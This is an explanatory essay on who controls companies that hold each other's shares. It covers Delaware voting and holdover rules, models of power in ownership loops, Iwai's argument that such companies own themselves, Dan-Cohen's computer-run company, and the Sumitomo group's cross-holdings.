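# Who controls companies that own each other

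## Owning, voting and controlling a company

Cross-ownership means that companies hold shares in one another. Japanese, German and French companies have used it widely, and it ranges from small stakes that strengthen a business relationship to arrangements in which the companies own most of each other's shares. At the extreme, company A owns all the shares of company B, and company B owns all the shares of company A, so no human being owns any part of either. Both companies still rent premises, borrow money and hire staff, and someone has to sign the contracts. Company law has settled rules on who may sign and who can dismiss the signatory, but those rules were written for chains of ownership that eventually end in people, and this chain is circular.

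An ownership loop is a set of companies whose shareholdings lead from one company to the next and back to the first. Looped shares are the shares that members of the loop hold in one another. An outside shareholder is a person or institution that owns shares in a member but is not part of the loop. Control is the power to choose and remove the people or systems that direct a company, and the company's owners do not always hold it.

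### Shares, boards and managers

A company is a legal person, which means that it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The economist Katsuhito Iwai (1999) points out in *Persons, Things and Corporations* that a shareholder who takes a gadget from the company's factory is a thief, because the gadget belongs to the company and the shareholder owns only a part of the company. An incorporated business therefore has two layers of ownership, in which shareholders own the company and the company owns the assets. Because a company can both own and be owned, ownership can form a loop when a company buys shares in another company that already holds shares in it.

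A share carries rights to money and votes. The money comes as dividends, the part of the profits that the company pays out, and as a portion of whatever remains after the debts if the company closes. A shareholder's cash-flow rights are the fraction of profits and assets they are ultimately entitled to, including what they receive through other companies. Voting rights are normally in the same proportion. In Delaware, the American state where many large companies register, the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the provisions after it give each share one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Dorofeenko, Lang and colleagues (2008) observe in *Who Controls Allianz?* that cross-ownership can make voting rights differ from cash-flow rights even when every share is of the same ordinary kind.

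A board of directors, not the shareholders, runs the company or supervises those who do. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The board usually appoints the managers, such as the chief executive and the head of finance, who handle daily business and sign most documents. American law calls these managers officers.

A company holds an annual meeting mainly so that shareholders can elect directors. Delaware's default rules require holders of a majority of the shares to take part, either in person or through a proxy, someone authorized to vote on their behalf. The candidates with the most votes then win, so an unopposed candidate can be elected with very few votes. In most companies, holders of a majority of the shares can also remove a director before the term ends without giving a reason.

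Views differ on how far this makes directors the servants of shareholders. The Delaware courts have repeatedly described directors as the "duly elected and authorized representatives of the stockholders". Iwai argues that directors are not the shareholders' agents, because shareholders can replace every member of the board but cannot abolish the board or take over its power to act in the company's name. He sees directors as fiduciaries of the company, people whom the law entrusts with powers that they may use only for another's benefit. The two views often lead to the same conclusions about an ordinary company, but they lead to different ones about a loop, because the shareholders whom the directors would represent are other companies in the loop.

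### How looped shares get their votes

When a shareholder is a company, some person, board or system has to decide how to vote its shares. That decision-maker is the company's voting agent, and is usually the board or a manager to whom the board has delegated the vote. The Delaware Code allows a shareholder's authorised officer, director, employee or agent to sign the document that appoints a proxy.

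Suppose that the two companies that own all of each other, A and B, can vote the shares they hold, which American law sometimes prevents. At A's annual meeting, B is the only shareholder. B's board tells its proxy which candidates to support, and those candidates become A's directors. Some months later B holds its own meeting, where A is the only shareholder. A's new directors now instruct A's proxy, and they would naturally re-elect B's board. Each board in effect elects the other, or itself if the same people sit on both, so neither risks being voted out as long as they stay on good terms.

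Real companies do send their own people to each other's boards. *French connection* (Auvray and Brossard, 2013), a study of large listed French companies, found that ownership ties, even stakes as small as 1 per cent, explained which companies shared directors. In the paper's account, the chain of command ordinarily runs from the main shareholder to the directors to the chief executive. The paper also reports evidence that cross-ownership lets chief executives entrench themselves, as one would expect when the chain loops back, so that the chief executive helps choose the shareholders' representatives.

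Shares that companies hold in each other can decide a vote even when they are not a majority. Levy and Szafarz's *Corporate Control with Cross-Ownership* (2011) describes two companies that hold 40 per cent of each other, while two outside shareholders each hold 30 per cent of both. If the outsiders agree, their 60 per cent decides any vote. If they disagree, the first company's decision depends on how the second votes its 40 per cent, and the second company's decision depends on how the first votes. Either result is then possible, given the outsiders' preferences, and the outcome can depend on the order in which the companies hold their meetings, according to the paper. A shareholding diagram may therefore not show who wins without information about who the voting agents are and which of them acts first.

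### Fully closed and majority-closed loops

In a fully closed loop, the member companies hold all of each other's shares, as A and B do above, so there are no outside shareholders. If A pays out a profit of 100 as a dividend, all of it goes to B. If B then pays it out, it returns to A, so no dividend reaches a person. Money can still leave the loop as salaries, fees, interest, taxes or gifts, and directors and managers authorise nearly all of these payments.

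In a majority-closed loop, the members hold more than half of each other's votes and outsiders own the rest. Suppose A and B each hold 60 per cent of the other, and the public holds 40 per cent of each. If A again pays out 100, its outside shareholders receive 40 and B receives 60. If B passes this on, 24 goes to its own outside shareholders and 36 returns to A. As the companies keep paying out what they receive, the total paid to outsiders approaches 100. Outsiders therefore have all of the cash-flow rights but only 40 per cent of the votes, and if the two boards cooperate, outsiders cannot elect a single director under the ordinary voting rules.

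Fully closed loops among large companies are very hard to find, partly for legal reasons. Iwai notes that many countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and France, generally prohibit a subsidiary (a company that another company controls) from holding its parent's shares, and B is clearly a subsidiary once A owns all of it. Closing the loop is also difficult in practice because large companies have usually raised money from outsiders, and all of them would have to be bought out.

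Majority-closed loops are more plausible, but even these seem uncommon. Iwai reproduces a 1993 survey from Japan, the country best known for cross-ownership, in which 586 public companies reported how much of their stock belonged to companies whose stock they held in return. The average was 23.4 per cent. Most companies were well short of a majority, and only about 9 per cent reported a figure above half. The survey included any return holding, however small, which may make the ties look tighter than they were, but it missed loops that pass through a third company.

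It is harder to find out who controls small private companies. An analysis of the British company register by the anti-corruption group Global Witness, *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks*, found 487 companies in circular structures "where they appear to control themselves". The figure does not separate full from partial closure. Far more companies, 336,224, declared no beneficial owner, meaning no individual with a large enough interest to be named. The count of 487 may also be too low. Tax Justice Network's *More beneficial ownership loopholes to plug* (2019) points out that a circle of three companies is obvious on paper, but one that runs through ten layers in different countries is much harder to spot.

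Less than half of the voting rights can be enough to control a company, because many shareholders never vote. Auvray and Brossard distinguish formal control, which requires more than half of all voting rights, from real control, which requires more than half of the votes at the meeting. If looped shares make up 40 per cent of a company and only 60 per cent of all shares are voted, including the looped ones, the looped shares carry two thirds of the votes.

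### When an election fails

A company may fail to elect directors because too few shareholders take part, the votes tie, or the board does not call the meeting. Company law usually deals with this through the holdover rule, which keeps directors in office until successors replace them. If the seats were treated as empty instead, nobody would be able to act for the company. Under the Delaware Code, each director stays until a successor is elected or the director resigns or is removed. Section 301 of the California Corporations Code likewise keeps a director in office after the term ends until a successor takes over. In Delaware, a missed meeting does not dissolve the company or undo the board's valid acts.

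The rule is meant to provide continuity, but it favours incumbents, the directors and managers already in office when a vote takes place, in every stalemate. They stay in office unless a challenger wins. The effect is stronger in the fully closed loop of A and B, because B's board can keep A's directors in office by doing nothing. A director's death or retirement need not force an election either. Unless the company's own rules provide otherwise, the Delaware Code lets the remaining directors fill vacancies, even if only one is left.

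If a board avoids an election by not holding the annual meeting, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, can order the company to hold one. It can do so once 30 days have passed since the date set for the meeting or, if no date was set, after 13 months without one. The shares represented at the ordered meeting count as a quorum, whatever the company's own rules require. Only a shareholder or director can request the order. In a majority-closed loop, an outsider with a single share can make the request, but the looped shares will probably win the vote. In a fully closed loop, the only shareholder is the other company, so only insiders can make the request.

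### Who might be in control

Several legal scholars have concluded that nobody owns a self-owning company, one that holds a controlling block of its own shares, directly or through others. Iwai collects their descriptions: Meir Dan-Cohen called such a company "ownerless", Alfred Conard called it "holderless", and Martin Wolff compared it to a foundation, which has assets and a purpose but no shareholders. They are right that a fully closed loop has no human owners. The companies in it can still be controlled, however, by whoever can choose or remove their directors. In the loop of A and B, each board has that power over the other.

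Iwai argues that the company owns itself. In his view, every share has a legal holder, and here the holder is the company, which has become as free of outside owners as a human being is. But he adds that a company's legal personality is a construct with no will of its own, and that a company can act only through people. So even if we accept that A owns itself through B, we still have to ask which people decide how the shares are voted.

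The obvious candidates are the incumbent managers. Levy and Szafarz (2017), in *Cross-Ownership*, argue that managers can use the practice to seize indirect voting rights and insulate their companies from outside control. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues, by contrast, treated cross-ownership in 2000 as a tool for an outside owner, such as a family, that wants control with a small investment. Suppose that A and B hold 45 per cent of each other and a family holds 6 per cent of each. If the family's nominees already run both boards, they can add the looped 45 per cent to the family's own 6 and win every election with 51 per cent, although the family is entitled to only about 11 per cent of the profits. Levy and Szafarz reply that this position is fragile, since a rival could buy a slightly larger stake and claim the same looped votes. Their objection is stronger against a family that relies on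 its shares alone than against one whose members hold the top jobs, as they often do. Auvray and Brossard cite earlier studies in which a member of the controlling family was chairman or chief executive in at least 60 per cent of cases.

Control may also lie with an outside authority, at least for a time. When a company cannot pay its debts, the decision over its assets effectively passes to its creditors, whoever holds the shares. Courts have a more general claim to control. Iwai imagines a self-owning company with no debts and no other dependants, and asks what could restrain its managers. He rules out contracts, because the managers would be negotiating with themselves, and takeovers, because the controlling shares are not for sale. He concludes that only fiduciary law is left, with judges enforcing the managers' duties of care and loyalty. But judges do not start cases themselves. Under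 the Delaware Code, the Court of Chancery can remove a director for disloyalty, after a conviction or an earlier judgment, when the company applies or a shareholder does so on its behalf. In a fully closed loop, the managers and their fellow board members act for both the company and its shareholders.

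## Two companies that own all of each other

The simplest ownership loop has two identical companies, A and B. They can start with small stakes in each other and increase them until each owns all of the other. As the stakes grow, the outside shareholders' claim on the assets stays the same until the last step, when it disappears. Their votes stop affecting the outcome once the companies hold more than half of each other.

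### What the shares are worth

Let e be the value of each company's own assets after debts, leaving out its shares in the other company. Let h be the fraction of the other company that it holds. All the shares of A together are worth some amount v, and because the companies are identical, all the shares of B are worth v too. A's shares are worth A's own assets plus its stake in B:

v = e + hv, and therefore v = e / (1 − h).

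If e is $100 million and h is one half, each company's shares are worth $200 million. Together, the two companies' shares are worth $400 million, although the assets behind them are worth only $200 million. *Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2012) uses a version of the same equation for any number of organisations to study how business failures spread.

The difference comes from counting the same assets more than once. A has $100 million of its own, and its half of B adds half of B's assets, or $50 million. But B owns half of A, so A's stake in B also includes a quarter of A's own assets, another $25 million. The next round adds $12.5 million, and the total approaches $200 million. In *Keiretsu, Proportional Representation, and Input-Output Theory*, Ellerman (1995) adds up series like this to work out who ultimately owns what in Japanese business groups.

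Outsiders hold the remaining fraction of each company, 1 − h. Their shares in each company are worth (1 − h)v = e, or $100 million, whatever the size of the mutual holding.

| Mutual holding (h) | Value of all shares in each company | Outsiders' votes in each company | Value of outsiders' shares in each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 100% | $100 million |
| 0.5 | $200 million | 50% | $100 million |
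| 0.9 | $1 billion | 10% | $100 million |
| 0.99 | $10 billion | 1% | $100 million |
| 1 | no finite value | none | no outsiders |

When h is 0.99, outsiders have 1 per cent of the votes and a claim on all of the value. The claim is worth that much only if the companies pass on whatever they receive, acting as what Ellerman calls "transmission belts". Suppose that both companies pay out everything they receive once a year. Each payment sends 1 per cent of the money to outsiders and 99 per cent to the other company, so outsiders would need 69 years to collect half of a single year's profit. The boards could pay more often, or not at all, and outsiders, with 1 per cent of the votes, could not replace them.

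A large mutual holding also makes it matter less which of the two companies an outsider has invested in. Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014), in the *Online Appendix* to their published paper, consider two companies that each hold half of the other. The outside shareholders of the first ultimately own two thirds of its assets and one third of the second's. If each company holds 99% of the other, the same calculation gives those shareholders just over half of the first company's assets and just under half of the second's.

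### Removing the last outsider

When h reaches 1, the equation becomes v = e + v, which has no finite solution unless e is zero. Each company still has the same $100 million of buildings, machines and cash, so neither has become infinitely rich. The equation has no solution because it values each company's shares by tracing the money to an outside owner, and neither company has one any more.

Economists usually exclude this case by assumption. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) assumes that outside investors hold at least part of every company. Elliott and colleagues assume the same, but note that it would be enough for every organisation to have some outside owner, either directly or through a chain of holdings. For example, suppose that B owns all of A, while A owns 99 per cent of B and outsiders own the other 1 per cent. By the equations, A's shares are then worth $19.9 billion and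 B's $20 billion. The outsiders' 1 per cent of B is worth $200 million, the value of all the assets in both companies.

This makes the last outside shares expensive to buy. If A and B each hold 99 per cent of the other and want to buy the rest at full value, each has to pay $100 million, which is everything it has, and they end up owning only each other. Borrowing the money would not help, because the new debt would reduce their net assets by the same amount. So if two companies own all of each other and still have valuable assets, they must have acquired the last outside shares for less than full value, perhaps as a gift, or have earned the assets afterwards. A low price is plausible, since outsiders who cannot make the boards pay dividends may be glad to sell.

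### How the companies vote

In Levy and Szafarz's model of shareholder voting, all the companies face the same yes-or-no question, and outside shareholders vote as they like. Each company adopts the answer that wins a majority at its own shareholder meeting, then casts all its votes in other companies for that answer. An outcome is stable when every company's answer matches that of the majority of its shareholders, because further meetings would not change anything.

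The model best fits votes on who should sit on the boards, such as whether to replace the directors of both A and B with a challenger's candidates, because replacing A's board changes who votes A's shares in B. On most other questions, a vote by A's shareholders does not oblige A's board to vote those shares the same way.

In a loop, each company's answer depends on the other's, so Levy and Szafarz give every company an initial answer. The companies then hold meetings one at a time, in random order, until the outcome is stable.

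In the fully closed pair, "all yes" and "all no" are both stable. If A and B both start with yes, each votes yes at the other's meeting, and neither answer changes. The same is true if both start with no. If A starts with yes and B with no, the result depends on which company meets first. If A does, B votes no as its only shareholder, and A's answer becomes no. A then votes no at B's meeting, so both end with no. If B meets first, both end with yes. The company that meets second therefore keeps its initial answer, and the other adopts it. The American companies Bendix and Martin Marietta fought in court in 1982 over which of them could vote first.

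If both companies held their meetings at the same moment, A would take B's no and B would take A's yes, and they would swap again at every later meeting. Levy and Szafarz point out that an earlier method by Crama and Leruth, in which all companies vote at once, can alternate like this forever, so in their own model only one company votes at a time.

### Measuring each company's power

The Banzhaf index normally measures how often one voter's choice changes the result, over all combinations of the other votes. If three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent of a company, any two of them form a majority, so each can change the result whenever the other two disagree. That happens in two of the four combinations of the other two's votes, so every shareholder has an index of 0.5, including the one with 2 per cent.

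Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Power and Control in Complex Networks* that the index suits single, isolated votes but works poorly for cross-ownership, because it requires each combination of votes to produce one definite result and a loop can produce two. Levy and Szafarz replace the definite result with a probability. To find A's power over a company, they calculate the probability that the company ends with yes when A starts with yes, averaging over the other initial answers and the order of the meetings. They then subtract the probability that it ends with yes when A starts with no.

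If A starts with yes in the fully closed pair, B is equally likely to start with yes or no. A always ends with yes in the first case and does so half the time in the second, so its probability of ending with yes is 0.75. If A starts with no, that probability is 0.25. The difference, 0.5, is A's index in itself. The two companies always end with the same answer, so 0.5 is also A's index in B, and B has the same power in both companies. In the model, the companies therefore share control equally, even though each owns all of the other.

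The equal split depends on the meetings being held in random order. If everyone knows that A will meet first, B's initial answer always wins, so B's index is 1 in both companies and A's is 0. The 0.5 is thus an average of two situations in which one side decides everything. Boards often have some influence over when their company meets, so the order is unlikely to be random in a real dispute.

Other measures of power rest on different assumptions. Abeltino and colleagues describe several indices that economists have designed for loops, and warn that they can give the same participant very different scores. One of them, in its original form, could give power to a participant whose vote never mattered. *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) found that measures that trace control along ownership links, in their basic form, greatly exaggerate the control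 of companies inside loops and of shareholders who own parts of those companies.

### When outsiders disagree

Levy and Szafarz also calculate the index for their pair of companies that each own 40 per cent of the other. Two outsiders, say a family and a fund, each own 30 per cent of each company. The outsiders decide any vote on which they agree. When they disagree, A and B are in the same position as the fully closed pair, with two stable outcomes.

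The family and the fund each have an index of 0.5 in both companies. A and B each have an index of 0.25 in themselves and in each other. This is because A and B affect the outcome only when the family and the fund disagree, which happens half the time, and they then share the decision equally.

These figures treat the initial answers of A and B as independent, but the same managers may choose both. Those managers would then decide every vote on which the family and the fund disagree, giving them an index of 0.5. Either outsider needs 30 per cent of the shares to have that much power, but the managers need not own any. In the fully closed pair, managers who chose both initial answers would have an index of 1.

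The outsiders lose their influence suddenly when the mutual holding passes one half. If it rises to 60 per cent, and the family and the fund keep 20 per cent each, the two have only 40 per cent of the votes even when they agree, so their index falls to zero.

### Does cross-ownership help a family or the managers?

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, examine ways for a shareholder to control companies while owning only a small part of them. In their simplest loop, the shareholder holds a fraction s of each of two companies, and each company holds a fraction h of the other. If s + h is more than one half, they argue, the shareholder has complete control and no takeover can end it. The shareholder is entitled to s / (1 − h) of the profits, which can be arbitrarily small. With a direct stake of 1 per cent and a mutual holding of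 49.5 per cent, the shareholder would control 50.5 per cent of the votes and be entitled to about 2 per cent of the profits.

Levy and Szafarz object that this works only if there is no other large outsider. In their example, the family's 30 per cent and the looped 40 per cent add up to 70, so the family meets the condition for complete control. But the fund meets it too, and they cannot both have complete control. The condition is enough only for a shareholder if the looped votes are already cast as that shareholder wishes.

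Their other objection, that a rival could buy a slightly larger stake, does not hold if the family's nominees already run both companies and stay loyal. In the earlier example, where the family owns 6 per cent of each company and the companies own 45 per cent of each other, a rival who bought every other share would have 49 per cent of each company and still lose both votes. The rival's larger stake would help only if the people voting the looped shares were undecided or willing to change sides.

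The same holdings give a very different result in Levy and Szafarz's model, which assumes that small shareholders split evenly between yes and no. If such shareholders own the other 49 per cent, B's 45 per cent always outweighs the family's 6 per cent at A's meeting. The family has an index of zero, and A and B share control as if there were no outsiders. Bebchuk and colleagues would give the family complete control. The results differ only because Bebchuk and colleagues in effect assume that the family has already chosen the companies' initial answers, while Levy and Szafarz make yes and no equally likely.

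The family's control therefore depends on the loyalty of whoever votes the looped shares. If A's managers turned against the family, they could vote A's 45 per cent of B for a new board. The family's 6 per cent could not stop them unless most of the small shareholders voted with it. B's new directors could then vote B's 45 per cent of A for the rebel managers. The family's best defence would be to use its own shares and B's to replace A's board first, but it would need to notice the rebellion in time and get A's meeting held before B's.

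This supports Levy and Szafarz's view that cross-ownership mainly benefits insiders. Applying their model to the German insurer Allianz, they find that the company has more power over itself than any of its shareholders. But the insiders may belong to the controlling family, and managers can lose control to one another. If two companies own all of each other and their boards disagree, the directors of the company that holds its shareholder meeting first can lose their seats to the other board's candidates.

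Neither of the real groups that Bebchuk and colleagues describe shows a family using a tiny stake to control a nearly closed loop, although their theory allows it. The Charoen Pokphand group in Thailand directly owned 33 per cent of CP Feedmill, one of its main companies. CP Feedmill owned 60 per cent of another member of the group, Bangkok Agro-Industrial, which owned only 5 per cent of CP Feedmill in return. The group therefore got far more votes in CP Feedmill from its direct stake than from the loop. The holdings they list for Indonesia's Lippo group after a reorganisation in 1996 form a chain, in which the Riady family had a majority of Lippo Securities, which held 27 per cent of Lippo Life, which held 40 per cent of Lippo Bank.

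Bebchuk and colleagues' analysis of incentives applies whoever is in control. They imagine a controller choosing between two projects. The worse project would bring the controller extra private benefits, such as a profitable deal with a relative's business, equal to 3 per cent of that project's value. A controller entitled to half of the profits will still choose the better project if it is worth at least 3 per cent more. A controller entitled to a tenth will choose it only if it is worth at least 27 per cent more. By the same formula, the family with about 2 per cent would need it to be worth almost 150 per cent more. On this reasoning, managers who own no shares would take the private benefits however much the companies lost, unless the law, their pay or concern for their reputation held them back.

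### Who chooses a company's first answer

Levy and Szafarz conclude that cross-ownership empowers managers, but their model has no managers, only companies and outside shareholders. It assigns the companies' initial answers as if by coin toss. In a real company, a voting agent chooses the answer, and the result can depend on who that agent is and what instructions they have to follow.

Ellerman shows that control depends on the instructions boards follow when they vote the shares their companies hold. A board can cast them all as one block, as in Levy and Szafarz's model, or divide them in the same proportions as its own shareholders' votes. Suppose the family holds 31 per cent of A and B, the fund holds 29 per cent, and the companies hold 40 per cent of each other. If the boards vote in blocks and the outsiders disagree, the boards decide the outcome with their 40 per cent. If the boards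 divide their votes, the 40 per cent splits 31 to 29, and the family wins both votes with about 51.7 per cent. The managers have no say under this rule, and the outsiders would decide every vote even if the companies held 99 per cent of each other.

Ellerman finds divided voting the more interesting assumption mathematically, but unrealistic. Real boards do not simply pass on their shareholders' votes. He concludes that when the companies in a Japanese group hold a majority of each other's shares, senior managers and bankers control the group. The circle of shareholdings makes this possible, but the managers must also be free to vote the looped shares as they choose.

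Dividing the votes would not work in a fully closed loop, because there are no outside votes to divide. B's board would have to ask its only shareholder, A, how to vote, and A's board would have to ask B. Someone has to decide without instructions from a shareholder. Suppose A has five directors and decides by majority. Any three can determine how A votes its shares in B. If B's meeting comes first, those three can gain control of both companies, without owning a share in either, by filling B's board with people who will later vote to keep them in office at A.

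## Twelve companies that together hold a majority of one another

Legislators can easily forbid two companies to own most of each other, because each is plainly the other's parent. Iwai describes a larger group that such a rule would not cover. Twelve companies each buy 5 per cent of every other, and none of their own shares. The other eleven then together hold 11 × 5 = 55 per cent of each company's votes, but no single company owns enough of another to count as its parent.

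### How small stakes become a majority

Iwai comes to the twelve companies after ruling out simpler arrangements. A company could buy a majority of its own shares, but many countries prohibited this when he wrote, and elsewhere such shares generally carried no votes. Two companies could hold a majority of each other, but the ban on subsidiaries owning their parents' shares prevents this. French law was stricter and barred a company from owning shares in another that held more than 10 per cent of it. Japan limited a bank to 5 per cent of any domestic company, and American law limited a bank's parent to 5 per cent of the voting shares in a company outside banking.

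Twelve companies that each hold 5 per cent of every other stay within all of these limits. Twelve is the smallest number that works, because in a group of eleven each company's ten partners would hold exactly half of it. If lawmakers cut the ceiling to 1 per cent, fifty-two companies could still hold a majority of one another, since each would have fifty-one partners with 51 per cent between them. Iwai concludes that it is "practically impossible to prevent corporations from becoming their own owners". That is true of rules that limit each holding separately. A law could instead cap the combined stakes of companies that own shares in one another, or suspend the votes attached to those stakes.

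Outsiders still own 45 per cent of each company, and the twelve companies together own the other 55 per cent, so they form a majority-closed loop. As in the two-company case, the outsiders keep their claim on all of the assets but lose the power to elect a board.

The group's majority is thin, however. If every outsider votes against one company's board and a single partner joins them, the vote is tied at 50 per cent each, and only the holdover rule keeps the board in office. If two partners join the outsiders, the board loses by 55 to 45. The board is safer when many outsiders don't vote. If only half of the outside shares are voted, all of them against the board, three partners can change sides and the board still wins by 40 to 37.5.

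The order of the meetings can decide a dispute within the group, just as it can between two companies. Suppose the outsiders split evenly and the twelve managements divide six against six. A company has no vote at its own meeting, so its side has five companies voting, with 25 per cent of the votes, against the other side's six, with 30 per cent. The first company to meet therefore loses its board to the opposing side, which then has seven companies to five. The larger side wins every later meeting, including those of its own members.

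### Whether anyone owns the group

Any company has two layers of ownership, because it is both a person that owns things and a thing that others own. Iwai argues that shareholdings can remove either role in practice. An investor who buys more than half of the shares can replace the managers or have the company's assets sold, so the company becomes little more than her property. When companies hold a majority of each other, no human being has that power over any of them. Only the company's role as a person then matters in practice, and Iwai therefore concludes that the twelve have become their own owners, "at least as a group".

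An obvious objection is that this explains nothing, because A owns B, which owns A, and so on without end. Iwai replies that the same regress is hidden in the familiar idea that a human being owns herself.

Iwai is right and Conard's term "holderless" is wrong, because a shareholder register for any of the twelve companies would list the other eleven as holders of the looped shares. Dan-Cohen's "ownerless" is defensible if "owner" means a human being with enough shares to take charge, but even then it fits a fully closed loop better than Iwai's example, where people still own 45 per cent of each company. Wolff compares such a group to a foundation, but a foundation's founder normally sets a purpose that its managers must serve, while companies can buy each other's shares without anyone setting one.

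Legal scholars also disagree about Iwai's premise that shareholders own the company. Wallace (2024), in *The Reality of Shareholder Ownership*, says most of them now deny it, but he defends it and compares the business company to a slave in Roman law. Iwai had used a similar comparison for a company under a dominant shareholder. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, also defends ownership by investors, against scholars who hold that a company cannot be owned.

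If those scholars are right that nobody can own a company, the twelve companies do not own themselves. But an ordinary company with a million human shareholders would then be ownerless too, so the word "ownerless" would not distinguish companies that own each other. The twelve would still differ from the ordinary company because other companies' managers cast most of the votes in each of them.

### Dan-Cohen's company without people

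Dan-Cohen took the idea of an ownerless company furthest in his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*. Reyes (2021) retells his story of an entrepreneur, Rupert Personless, in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*. Personless and several partners set up Personless Corporation to make small widgets. The business grows, hires employees, runs factories and sells shares to the public. As the number of shareholders rises, the founders retire and professional managers effectively take control.

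The company next buys back all of its shares, which leaves it without an owner. It also dismisses all its employees and hands the management over to computers. No human being is left in the company, and Dan-Cohen argues that this makes little difference to its widget production or its legal position. Personless Corporation can still enforce its contracts and property rights, and it must still perform its obligations. It still gives money to local charities and supports political candidates whose positions suit its business.

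Dan-Cohen meant the story as a test of the habit of treating companies as persons. He reasons that if the law can treat a company the same way after the last human has left, the company's resemblance to a person cannot justify that treatment. He suggests thinking of a company as an "intelligent machine", which forces lawyers to look at how the organisation works. Laukyte (2021) explains in *The intelligent machine* that Dan-Cohen would justify a company's rights by their usefulness to society, and would not generally extend to it the rights that protect individual freedom.

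The story does not fully explain how a company could lose its last owner. Buying out every shareholder at full value would cost Personless Corporation everything it had, as it would the last two members of a closed loop. Under the American model statute that Iwai cites, shares a company buys back are treated as never issued and carry no votes, so once the company had bought them all, nobody could elect a board. The old directors would stay in office, and because Delaware requires directors to be human, at least one person there would keep the legal power to overrule the computers.

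Without that person, the story would come closer than Iwai's twelve companies to a case in which nobody is in control. The last managers chose the computers, which no shareholder could remove after the buyback, whereas the managers of any eleven of Iwai's companies can together vote out the management of the twelfth. Reyes cites another law professor, Elizabeth Pollman, who objects that a company with no human involvement seems implausible. Reyes replies that new technology now allows close approximations, including businesses run by software.

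### Managers who represent "the company itself"

Iwai's account of self-ownership leaves open who acts for the company, a question he takes up later in the same article. He regards the directors and managers as the company's fiduciaries and compares them to a doctor who has to operate on an unconscious patient. The patient can't choose the doctor or give instructions, so the law requires the doctor to act for the patient's benefit. Iwai warns that managers may come to treat the company's powers as their own, because their decisions count as the company's.

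It is unclear what goal a company that owns itself would have. Iwai's answer is the survival and growth of the organisation. Over the years, its employees build up skills, routines and relationships with customers that are valuable inside the company but worth little outside it. Neither the shareholders nor any one employee can take these away and sell them. Iwai therefore thinks it reasonable for such a company to spend part of its profits on maintaining and expanding itself.

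This gives the managers only a very loose purpose, since they can defend almost any expansion as growth. Iwai relies on the courts to hold them to their duties. Yet he mentions in a footnote that Japanese courts had traditionally been lenient in applying those duties, with "very unfortunate consequences" for the performance of Japanese companies. So by his own account, the most important safeguard was weak in the country where self-owning groups came closest to existing.

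*Some Aspects of Corporate Governance in Japan* (Koyama, 2007) describes the Japanese economist Hiroshi Okumura's view that the managers of large Japanese companies represent "the company itself" rather than the shareholders or the employees. Okumura traces this to two waves of share buying by companies. The first came in the early 1950s, after the government relaxed its restrictions on such holdings. The second began in the late 1960s, when Japan was opening up to foreign capital and managers looked for friendly shareholders as a defence. Individuals ended up with a small part of all shares, and dividends were often lower than the interest on savings.

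Okumura also explains how managers stayed in charge even though the law let shareholders elect the directors. Companies that held shares in another company usually sent it a blank proxy, which let its managers cast those companies' votes as they wished. The shareholders' meeting then approved the managers' candidates. In practice, the president picked the directors and, when he retired, his own successor. The internal auditors, who were supposed to check the managers, were typically employees who had not made it onto the board.

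A blank proxy changes who votes the looped shares. If B's board instructs its own proxy, B's managers decide how B's shares in A are voted, but if B sends a blank proxy, A's managers decide. Each company's managers then re-elect themselves with votes that belong to its partners. The partners could always take their votes back by filling in the form, so this works only as long as they are content. The managers said they served "the company itself", but the president chose the directors.

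Hiroyuki Itami, another Japanese scholar, thought a wider group held power. Koyama reports his view that large Japanese companies belonged to their shareholders in principle and to their long-serving employees in reality. These employees included the managers, who had risen from their ranks. A 1988 survey that Iwai reproduces helps somewhat in choosing between Itami and Okumura. Managers were asked to pick their three most important goals. Only 2.7 per cent of the 724 Japanese companies chose capital gains for shareholders, compared with 63 per cent of the 73 American ones. But the Japanese managers seldom chose their employees either, with 3.8 per cent picking keeping staff and 7.7 per cent picking better benefits. They most often chose new products and businesses, at 60.8 per cent, and market share, at 50.6 per cent.

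These answers fit Okumura's description better than Itami's. But growth also protects jobs, and managers who took lifetime employment for granted may have seen no need to list it. The answers also show only what managers said they wanted, which is weaker evidence about who could remove those managers. Iwai (2025) still defends the broader argument in *What is a Business Corporation?*, citing a 1991 survey in which British and American managers regarded the company as belonging to its shareholders alone, while Japanese, German and French managers did not.

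### The Sumitomo group in 1993

Sumitomo was one of six large groups of Japanese companies linked by shareholdings, each with a bank at its centre. Iwai reproduces a table of the stakes that Sumitomo's twenty core companies held in one another in 1993. Nearly every company owned shares in nearly every other, as in his imaginary group of twelve, but the stakes were far from equal. The examples below come from his figures, and the middle column adds up the stakes held by the group's four financial companies: the bank, the trust bank, the life insurer and the marine insurer.

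| Company | Held by other core members | Of which the financial companies held | Largest holder in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo Real Estate | 17.2% | 12.4% | Sumitomo Trust Bank, 5.1% |
| Sumitomo Bank | 19.3% | 10.7% | Sumitomo Life, 6.1% |
| Sumitomo Chemical | 23.9% | 20.3% | Sumitomo Life, 8.9% |
| NEC | 26.4% | 19.2% | Sumitomo Life, 6.8% |
| Sumitomo Corporation | 32.8% | 18.6% | Sumitomo Trust Bank, 5.8% |
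| Sumitomo Bakelite | 48.2% | 19.1% | Sumitomo Chemical, 21.6% |
| Sumitomo Light Metals | 48.2% | 15.9% | Sumitomo Metals, 23.3% |

The other members' combined stake did not reach a majority in any of the companies. It came close at Bakelite and Light Metals, but in each case one large shareholder held nearly half of the group's stake, and Iwai regards Light Metals as essentially a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metals. At most of the others, the financial companies held more than half of the group's stake. Sumitomo Bank held no more than 5 per cent, the legal limit for a bank, in any of the companies.

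Sumitomo Life does not belong to the loop, although it was the largest group shareholder in nine of the other nineteen companies. As a mutual insurer it had no shares, so the other members could not own part of it or vote on its management in return. Without its stakes, the average holding by other core members falls from about 29 per cent to about 23 per cent.

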